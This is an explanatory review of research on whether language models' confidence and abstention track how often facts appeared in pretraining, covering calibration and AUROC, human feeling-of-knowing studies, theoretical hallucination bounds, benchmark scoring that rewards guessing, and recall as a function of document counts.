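# Whether language models' sense of knowing tracks their exposure to facts in training

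## Exposure, knowledge and the sense of knowing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers begin with pretraining, the longest stage of building the model, in which they adjust the program until it predicts the text of an enormous corpus well. Most of what the finished model can state about the world comes from this stage. The corpus mentions some people and events millions of times, but many others, known as the long tail, only a handful of times each.

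When such a model is asked a factual question, it can also give some sign of whether it is able to answer, such as a percentage, a hedge, an "I don't know", or a pattern in its internal activity. Here, "sense of knowing" refers to all of these signs and does not imply that the model experiences anything. The signs are much more useful if they track what the model learned about the fact than if they track something cruder, such as how familiar a name looks, but it is surprisingly hard to tell which they track.

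### A famous person and an obscure one

If asked in which city Marie Curie was born (Warsaw), a large model will very probably answer correctly and sound sure. If asked which hall of fame Lonnie LeaVell helped to found (the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame), it may decline to answer or fluently name some other institution. Its confidence ought to be lower on the LeaVell question, and probably is, but that drop alone explains little because other things drop with it.

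Entity exposure is the number of times the pretraining text mentions the person. Fact exposure is the number of times it states the particular fact asked about. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Many texts mention Curie, but only a small part of that text names her eldest sister, Zofia. LeaVell may show the opposite pattern, with few mentions but a good share of them probably about the hall of fame, since little else about LeaVell has reached print.

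Recall is the ability to produce a fact in answer to an ordinary question. A model that was exposed to a fact may fail to recall it, even if it encoded the fact well enough to complete a sentence like the one it learned from. Correctness, finally, is whether the answer given is true. A model with no memory of Curie's birthplace could guess Warsaw because she was Polish, and a model can also repeat an error that appeared many times in its corpus.

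If a model's sense of knowing tracked entity exposure, it would be as strong for the sister's name, Zofia, as for Warsaw. If it tracked fact exposure, it would be weaker for the sister's name. If it tracked recall, its strength would depend on whether the model can recall "Zofia".

### How researchers measure them

Researchers can search a model's training corpus if it is public. They measure entity exposure by counting the documents that contain the name, and usually measure fact exposure by counting the documents that contain both the name and the answer, such as "Curie" and "Warsaw". Both counts are approximations. A search for "Marie Curie" misses "Maria Skłodowska", and a search for a common name combines mentions of different people. A page can also mention Curie and Warsaw without saying that she was born there. Most commercial developers keep their corpora private, so researchers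 studying their models use a popularity proxy, usually Wikipedia page views. Page views measure how often people read about an entity rather than how often the corpus mentions it, and they are a poor guide for little-known entities.

Testing whether a model can recall a fact takes repeated questioning, since a single wrong answer may be bad luck. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled thirty answers to each question from the model's own probabilities and measured what the model knew by the share that were right. A model can score well on this measure by guessing. In an example they attribute to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 will be right about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

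Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, vary the wording as well. If a model first answers wrongly but any rephrasing, change of instruction or change in how it picks tokens gets the right answer, they count the fact as accessible. If every variant gets a committed wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. About ten rephrasings gave labels that agreed well with those from thirty. Because one more rephrasing might always succeed, the confabulation rate is an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. The test is also lenient about what counts as recall. In the two models they studied most closely, the median accessible question got a right answer on only one in eight to one in six rephrasings, and some of those will be lucky guesses where there are few plausible answers.

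Researchers can measure a model's sense of knowing by its stated confidence or its token-probability confidence. Stated confidence is a rating or probability that the model gives in words. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Experimenters can use the probability of the answer itself, but that probability is split between equivalent wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". It is often cleaner to ask the model whether it can answer and measure the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

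Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not refusing a harmful request. How often models abstain depends heavily on whether the prompt invites them to, so a low rate may reflect the instructions more than the model.

Finally, researchers can record a model's internal activity while it processes a question and train a small classifier to predict whether the answer will be right. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, the activity contains information about whether the model will answer correctly. However, the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about the fact itself. For example, a classifier trained on questions about both famous and obscure people can score well by detecting fame. Activity that differs between entities a model recognises and those it does not is a familiarity signal, but finding such a signal does not show what it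 represents.

### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is one of two standard statistics that summarise how well a model's confidence matches its success. When a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to a set of answers, about 70% of them are correct. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence into ten equal groups, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps.

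AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A hypothetical model shows what these numbers can leave out. It answers one question about each of 100 famous people, with 90% confidence every time, and gets 90 right. It then answers one question about each of 100 obscure people, with 60% confidence every time, and gets 20 right.

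| Questions | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on famous people | 90% | 90 | 10 | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 100 on obscure people | 60% | 20 | 80 | 40 points | 0.5 |
| All 200 | 75% on average | 110 | 90 | 20 points | 0.85 |

The 0.85 comes from pairing each of the 110 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 7,200 of them (90 × 80), the right answer concerns a famous person and the wrong one an obscure person, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 2,500 pairs, both answers come from the same group and tie. Each tie counts as half, which adds 1,250. In the remaining 200, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The total is 8,450 out of 9,900, or about 0.85.

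The model's AUROC of 0.85 comes entirely from differences in confidence between groups. Most readers would take that score as good evidence that a model can tell what it knows, but this model's confidence never varies within a group. It therefore can't help someone asking about a particular obscure person tell whether that person is one of the 20 the model is right about or one of the 80 it is wrong about.

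Better calibration would not fix this. Lowering the model's confidence on obscure people from 60% to 20% would make it perfectly calibrated in both groups but leave every AUROC in the table unchanged. If it instead gave 55% confidence on all 200 questions, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Park and colleagues address a related problem. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can claim to know every answer, and its claims will match the outcome 90% of the time. In their trivia tests, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw match of three commercial models, 90.7%, while claiming to know the answer to 96% of the questions. They therefore prefer a statistic called type-2 *d′*, which compares how often a model claims to know the answer on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong, after converting each rate to a position on a bell curve.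 A score of zero means the model's claims don't distinguish between the two groups of questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest, at 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This removes the advantage of always saying yes, but it doesn't solve the problem of groups. Suppose the invented model says "yes" to every famous person and "no" to every obscure one. It would then say yes to 82% of the questions it gets right and 11% of those it gets wrong, for a *d′* of about 2.1, roughly double the best score that Park and colleagues report for any real model. To test whether a model can distinguish between facts, an experimenter has to control for fame by comparing questions about equally well-known people, different facts about one person, or the same question put to two models trained on different text.

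### The claim that models mostly know what they know

Early results on calibration were discouraging. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

The more hopeful view comes largely from a study by Kadavath and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, of models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration generally improved with size. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, which suggests that comparing options is easier for a model than judging whether any of them is true.

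Models then answered a question, received that answer back as a proposed answer, and labelled it true or false. P(True) is the probability a model assigned to "true". With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above one half were correct much more often than answers in general.

P(IK), the probability that "I know", comes closer to a sense of knowing because the model gives it before producing any answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model, then trained it and the rest of the model on trivia questions labelled by the thirty-answer method. P(IK) therefore shows what a model can learn to report about itself, which may be more than it would signal without this training. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC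 of 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model must guess the last word of a passage.

One of their examples is a question about the rodeo hall of fame that LeaVell helped to found. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the Wikipedia article was placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, though nobody had trained the model to use source material. P(IK) therefore depends on the information available to the model, not just on the wording of the question.

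Still, 0.864 is about what the invented model scored by separating famous people from obscure ones. Kadavath and colleagues recognized a similar problem, that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general and have little to do with the particular model. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design, A and B. A had trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and B on a single pass mixed with a larger body of lower-quality web text. They compared the models' P(IK) on the trivia questions that only one of the two got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's.

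The gap is in the expected direction but small. A second test gave a similar result. Both models were trained to predict which questions A could answer, and they did equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. When they were trained to predict which questions B could answer, B did modestly better than A, at 0.872 against 0.846. A model with different training data could thus predict most of what P(IK) captured, as one would expect if P(IK) mostly reflected how difficult questions are in general, which surely depends in part on how famous the facts are. A smaller part does seem to be specific to the individual model, but nobody counted how often either corpus stated the facts in question, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether that part follows exposure to them.

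### The human feeling of knowing

Psychologists faced much the same problem with people. People who cannot recall a name are often sure they know it, and this feeling of knowing predicts moderately well whether they will later pick the right answer from a list. An early explanation was that a monitor in the mind directly checks whether the item is in memory.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic to test what the feeling of knowing responds to. Participants saw unfamiliar problems such as 23 × 27, some of them repeatedly, and each time had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. They mostly decided well. But when Reder and Ritter varied exposure to whole problems and exposure to their parts separately, the feeling of knowing tracked exposure to the parts more closely than it tracked knowledge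 of the answer. When a familiar pair of numbers came back with the multiplication sign changed to a plus sign, or the reverse, participants were as likely to think they knew the answer as they were with the original problem.

Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, ruled out the possibility that participants had simply begun to recall the old problem's answer. Participants had to choose between retrieving and calculating every time they saw a problem, but they got to answer some problems on only two showings in seven. They knew the answers to about 10% of these problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones. Yet after the same total time looking at a problem, they chose "retrieve" equally often for both kinds.

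Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, proposed that people infer that they know something from whatever comes to mind while they search for it, and that they cannot check directly whether those clues are right (Koriat, 1993). Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, describes participants trying to remember strings of letters such as BKRN. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they could report, including wrong ones. It still predicted success well, because 90% of the letters they reported were right. The feeling is misleading for questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. On one set of these questions, participants estimated that they had about a 90% chance of recognising the answer among four options, but they recognised it only 35% of the time. It is less settled whether the correctness of the clues really makes no difference to the feeling,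 and Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, describe the earlier results as inconsistent.

The two accounts are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity first determines whether a person searches memory at all, and that the sense of knowing then depends on the clues the search turns up. Consistent with this, they found that the amount of accessible information mattered mostly when the question itself was familiar.

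Familiar cues can also make people readier to answer without knowing more. In *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013), students learned pairs of words after rating half of the cue words for pleasantness, which was meant to make those cues seem familiar. In the recognition tests of the first three experiments, familiar cues cut "don't know" answers from 34% to 29%. When the third experiment required an answer every time, accuracy was 69% with familiar cues and 68% with the others. The students' ability to tell their own right answers from their wrong ones did not measurably change either.

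The human work suggests hypotheses about language models but is not evidence about them. A person in these experiments saw a word some minutes earlier, whereas a model's exposure consists of small adjustments over an enormous corpus, and the two may not leave similar traces. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses the vocabulary of the human research. If models resemble Reder and Ritter's participants, their confidence should rise with exposure to a name even when exposure to the fact stays the same, and they should abstain too rarely on questions about well-known people. Koriat's account predicts a narrower problem, with names that call up plenty of related text in which the fact itself is missing. When Koriat and Levy-Sadot asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, none got it right and 42% named a wrong state. For the College of William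 and Mary, participants mostly had no answer, which did them less harm.

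## What statistical theory predicts about rare facts

Statistical theory gives a reason to expect errors about rare facts whatever the model's design. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any model that predicts text well must also write some false statements, at a rate that depends on how many facts were missing from its training data.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They call facts like this arbitrary. No rule connects one person's lunch with another's, but real text contains many such facts, so a good predictor has to allow for new ones. If a model writes such sentences as often as they occur in real text, nearly all of its new ones will be false. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules, and the theory gives no reason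 to expect errors there.

### Estimating how much was never seen

The bound depends on what share of future text will state facts that never appear in the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such a share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of observations in a sample that occur exactly once. Kalai and Vempala apply it to facts as the monofact rate, the fraction of training statements whose fact appears exactly once in the training data.

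Suppose a sample contains 10,000 statements, and 2,000 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the sample. The monofact rate is then 20%. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact doesn't appear among the other 9,999. The next statement from the same source should have about the same chance of stating a fact that isn't in the sample.

A fact with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* statements with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Summing this over all facts and dividing by *n* gives the expected monofact rate, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). That sum is also the expected total probability of the facts missing from a sample of *n* − 1 statements, since each fact has a (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) chance of being missing. In the example, then, about 20% of the probability belongs to facts that the model has never seen.

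The 2,000 facts the model saw once serve only to estimate how many others are missing from its training data. The theory does not predict that the model will get these 2,000 wrong, and a model that memorised its training data could get them all right. The theory therefore separates facts the model never saw from facts it saw at least once. It does not predict that accuracy will climb gradually from one mention to ten or a thousand.

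### The bound and its assumptions

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3*e*^(−*s*)/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*)

The example assumes 99% certainty (*δ* = 0.01), a perfectly calibrated model and a million false statements for every true one.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | Estimated probability of unseen facts | 0.20 |
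| Miscalibration | Mismatch between the model's probabilities and real text | 0 |
| 3*e*^(−*s*)/*δ* | Allowance for unseen statements that happen to be true; *e*^(−*s*) is the ratio of true statements to false ones | 0.0003 |
| √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*) | Sampling error in the estimate, for *n* statements | 0.062 |

At least 14% of the model's statements will be false. With a million statements and the same monofact rate, the sampling error falls to 0.006 and the minimum rises to about 19%.

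Calibration here concerns how often statements occur in text, whereas in the previous section it concerned how often answers are right. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the statements to which it gives a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in real text. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%, which is their share of real text. Since the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, almost all of that 20% goes to false ones.

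Kalai and Vempala assume that the training statements are true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that the documents are independent draws from a fixed source. They also assume that the model writes without a prompt and that false statements far outnumber true ones (sparsity). Their most demanding assumption is regularity, which means that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of occurring. They also prove a weaker bound under a relaxed form of regularity.

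### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar result by a route that also covers other kinds of error. They compare writing valid statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement more probability than each false statement would get from an even split of all the model's probability among them. They prove that

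error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The judge makes some errors by accepting false statements. The model gives each of these more probability than it would get if all the probability were divided equally among the false statements, so if the judge accepts 5% of false statements, the model writes false statements at least 5% of the time. The judge also makes errors by rejecting valid statements. The model rarely writes these because it gives them little probability. But a calibrated model must write improbable statements as often as they occur in real text, so it writes false ones in their place. The factor of two arises because false and valid statements each make up half of the judge's test.

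Spelling is easy to judge, and models seldom misspell. The judge can only guess about birthdays missing from the training data, so if they account for 20% of the probability, it gets half of them wrong, or 10% of the total. Doubling that gives an error rate of 20%.

Kalai and colleagues extend the bound on arbitrary facts to questions and allow the training text to contain "I don't know". Their version suits birthdays better. Each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, so at 99% certainty the true-to-false term in the earlier bound is 0.82, which makes that bound useless. The corresponding term in the newer bound is 2/364, or about 0.005. However, the newer bound has a larger allowance for sampling error, which is 0.90 for 10,000 examples and 0.04 for ten million.

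They also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements it rates most likely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple corrections. Later stages of training optimize for other things. On one multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

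### Calibration without a sense of knowing

A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated by this definition, but its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

The proofs for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the 2025 paper, contain a less extreme example, a model that memorises every answer in its training data, picks at random when it has never seen the answer, and says "I don't know" exactly as often as people do in the training text. Suppose that text gives a date for 90% of birthday questions and "I don't know" for the other 10%. The model then gives the right date 90% of the time for people whose birthdays it has seen, and a random date 90% of the time for everyone else. It abstains on 10% of questions in both cases, so its abstentions give no information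 about which birthdays it knows.

The model assigns a probability of 90% to a birthday it has seen, but only about 0.25% to each possible date for an unknown person. Anyone who could inspect these token probabilities could separate the two cases perfectly, but a user who sees only the answer could not. The theorems cannot settle whether a real trained network contains or uses such a signal, because they hold for any method of learning. They relate a model's errors to its exposure to facts without requiring the model to represent that exposure. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between their bound and evidence that models can detect their own fabrications, since even an ideal model would fabricate if its objective were to predict text.

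The birthday model could avoid every error by saying "I don't know" whenever it had never seen the answer, provided it could tell which answers it lacked. It would then abstain far more often than the training text does, so it would no longer be calibrated. If 20% of the probability belonged to unseen answers, its miscalibration would be 0.2, which cancels the 0.2 from facts seen once and lowers the bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

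### Why grading rewards guessing

Models do not reliably abstain even when told to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that such guessing persists largely because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

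In the journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 factual questions, every model made fewer errors but also got fewer answers right, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject the remedy. This supports the claim that current tests discourage abstention, but it does not show how much of today's guessing they have caused.

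Their proposal is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A model with a 90% chance of being right can expect to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points on average.

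Under this rule, a model can raise its score by abstaining even if it can't distinguish the individual facts it has learned from those it hasn't. The invented model in the previous section was 90% confident about each of 100 famous people and got 90 right. It was 60% confident about each of 100 obscure people but got only 20 right. With *t* = 0.75, it would answer only the questions about famous people and score 90 − (10 × 3) = 60, compared with −160 if it answered all 200. It would gain those 220 points by detecting only whether a person was famous, but would give up its 20 correct answers about obscure people. If it could identify exactly which of its answers were right, it would score 110.

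### Objections to the theory

Calibration may matter less than the original paper's title suggests. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the sparsity assumption and the half of the regularity assumption under which all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They showed that any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Nearly all of the probability it gives to new statements is likely to fall on false ones. Making a model less calibrated therefore doesn't prevent falsehoods unless the model also stops making new claims. This fits with Kalai and colleagues' reply that models can abstain, since "I don't know" makes no new claim about the world.

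A more serious weakness is that regularity rules out informed guessing. Das and Srivastava note that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, and its meaning makes it no more or less believable. Real facts are seldom so arbitrary, and a model that has never read where someone was born can still make a reasonable guess from the person's name and language. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for partly predictable facts, and that some features of real text, such as documents containing several facts, could lower the minimum error rate.

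The bound is also hard to check on a large model, because measuring calibration over the meanings of statements is often computationally infeasible. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound in controlled training experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They treat it as a qualitative guide because the size of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data.

### Facts that were seen but poorly stored

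The theory does not explain well why language models often invent academic references. Most papers appear repeatedly in a large corpus, in other papers' bibliographies, on their authors' CVs and in indexes, so few references should be missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may instead be the model's limited capacity.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account based on superposition, the idea that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions in its internal activity. Because the facts overlap, retrieving one also picks up interference from others. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Repetition in training strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference because it has more room to keep facts apart. Typical interference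 between two facts is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would halve it.

To test this, they asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of scholarly works to some with fewer than 50, and checked the references against bibliographic databases. References were more accurate for topics with more published work. In 16 models of known size that use all their parameters for every token, model size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within individual model families, these two factors explained 74–94%.

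This account and the monofact bound are competing explanations of invented references, but they describe different failures and could both be right. A larger model trained on the same data still cannot learn a fact that was missing from it, whereas a larger model or more repetition should help if the fact was present but its signal was weak. The results favour the weak-signal explanation for references, but they do not show that superposition is the mechanism. Smith and colleagues describe their formula as motivated by superposition, not derived from it. The number of works on a topic is also only a proxy for popularity, and it rises with the number of different papers available to cite as well as with how often each one is mentioned. The models also generated their own lists of references, which may overrepresent the ones they had stored best.

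If Smith and colleagues are right, the strength of a stored signal would partly reflect a model's exposure to a fact in training, and the model could in principle use it to decide whether to answer. Their experiment gave the models little opportunity to decline, because the researchers asked for ten references and allowed no commentary. In 912 requests they recorded one refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration.

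## How recall depends on the number of mentions in training

A model's sense of knowing is well founded only if it tracks what determines whether the model can answer. Exposure to the fact in training is the obvious candidate. In models whose training text researchers can search, recall rises steeply, on average, with the number of times a fact is mentioned. But individual facts often depart from this trend, so even a model with perfect information about its exposure could misjudge many of its answers.

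### Counting the documents that connect two names

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document of several public training corpora. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. They then used two standard question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to test models trained on those corpora. The largest model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

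Fame could explain part of this, since documents that mention only Dante or only Florence also become more common as the joint count rises. Each single count did correlate with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions where the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous subject brought no advantage when hardly any text connected it with the answer. A sense of knowing that tracked exposure to the individual entities would therefore be wrong on these questions.

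Questions about rare facts were no harder to understand than the others. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest related training documents, and models given the right paragraph showed a similar pattern. The answers to these questions may still have been harder to memorise.

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus. They picked 100 questions at each level of document count, deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did clearly worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. This is good evidence that exposure matters, but the experiment compares all of the relevant documents with none, so it cannot show how much each additional mention contributes. It also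 does not separate exposure to a fact from exposure to an entity, because deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes a good deal of text about Dante.

### Page views and the long tail since 2022

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used popularity as a proxy instead of counting mentions, partly because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from the public fact database Wikidata. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 least popular, its best version scored 19%, only slightly more than the 15% scored by a model with 6 billion parameters.

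The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. It also depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity when the question asked for a film's director but not when it asked for a country, probably because a model can often guess a country from the look of a name.

Popularity still helped predict when to trust a model's memory. Mallen and colleagues let the models answer from memory when page views exceeded a threshold set separately for each relation, and otherwise gave them text to consult. The best such system reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. A model that could estimate popularity itself might improve in the same way.

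Both studies were pessimistic about recall of rarely mentioned facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Far smaller models now answer many obscure questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on up to 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At a given size, a later release date made no measurable difference, which suggests that the gains come mostly from larger models. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth tier, which consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, had got wrong. On the seventh tier, the best models reached 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses.

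Li also gives an example of a model that had learned of an entity but not its details. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

The academic references that Smith and colleagues collected show that larger models can recall less-cited papers. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a 405-billion-parameter version. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, still did worse on an obscure topic. It scored 0.90 out of 1 for its references on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 scholarly works.

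### Why counts of the same fact differ

A string count searches for a name, and it is hard to widen the search without adding errors. Adding "Buffalo" to a search for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, finds more passages about the team but also passages about the city and the animal. An entity-linked count uses software to decide which entity each mention refers to. Researchers can use either method to count how often a subject and an answer appear together, which is the usual way to approximate exposure to a fact.

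The choice of how to find mentions can matter a great deal. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities throughout English Wikipedia using editors' hyperlinks, entity-linking software and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. When they used these labels to retrieve many passages for each entity, a language model judged that more than 97% concerned the right one, compared with 84% for a search for the exact standard name and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included the entity's other names.

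Co-occurrence counts also contain errors, because a document can mention both names without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten documents might therefore include only three or four that state the fact. Long documents add another error, because training usually splits them into shorter sequences, and two names in the same document may end up in different sequences. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared counts by document with counts by training sequence and found this error to be small for the open model OLMo.

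Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve small models on their labelled Wikipedia and tested them on PopQA. In the model they examined, accuracy followed the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed page views or the count for either entity alone.

Merullo and colleagues found the same ordering in models' internal representations. For some relations, such as a country's capital, a single linear formula can convert a model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. How well the formula worked for a relation correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers appeared together on average, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer. They could also use the quality of these formulas to estimate roughly how often a term appeared in a corpus, even for a model they had not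 used to develop the method. Estimates based on the model's output probabilities were much poorer. A trained network therefore contains some information about how often it saw a term that its answers reflect only weakly, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model uses that information to judge what it knows.

### Following facts through training

OLMo's developers also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to test an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The correlation between the probability of recall and the logarithm of the number of documents containing both a fact's subject and its answer was weak for the first 10,000 training steps, but it reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step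 400,000. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 to 100 documents helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

A correlation this high describes averages over many facts. To predict recall of individual facts, Liu and colleagues chose the best single cutoff for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. In English, the cutoff was 108 documents and the predictions were right 82% of the time. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been almost as accurate.

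In the other languages, the model recalled many facts that fell below the cutoff, including 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The model's internal representations matched their English counterparts more closely for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong, which supports this explanation. However, many of the cases involve continents or religions, which are easy to guess because there are few possible answers. If transfer explains the rest, a count in one language understates the model's effective exposure to a fact.

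The LMEnt models can be studied in more detail, because Gottesman and colleagues know which facts each training step contained. They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. Frequent facts were the most likely to be learned, but the model also forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times between tests, and it learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Some of this may be noise, since a single right answer, which could be a lucky guess, was enough for a fact to count as learned.

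Wording seems to matter too. Among facts with more than a thousand joint mentions, those the model got right had a higher share of passages that name both entities instead of using a phrase like "the 47th president". The timing of learning also varied by type of fact, with the model learning most about countries in the last fifth of training and most about religions in the fifth before it.

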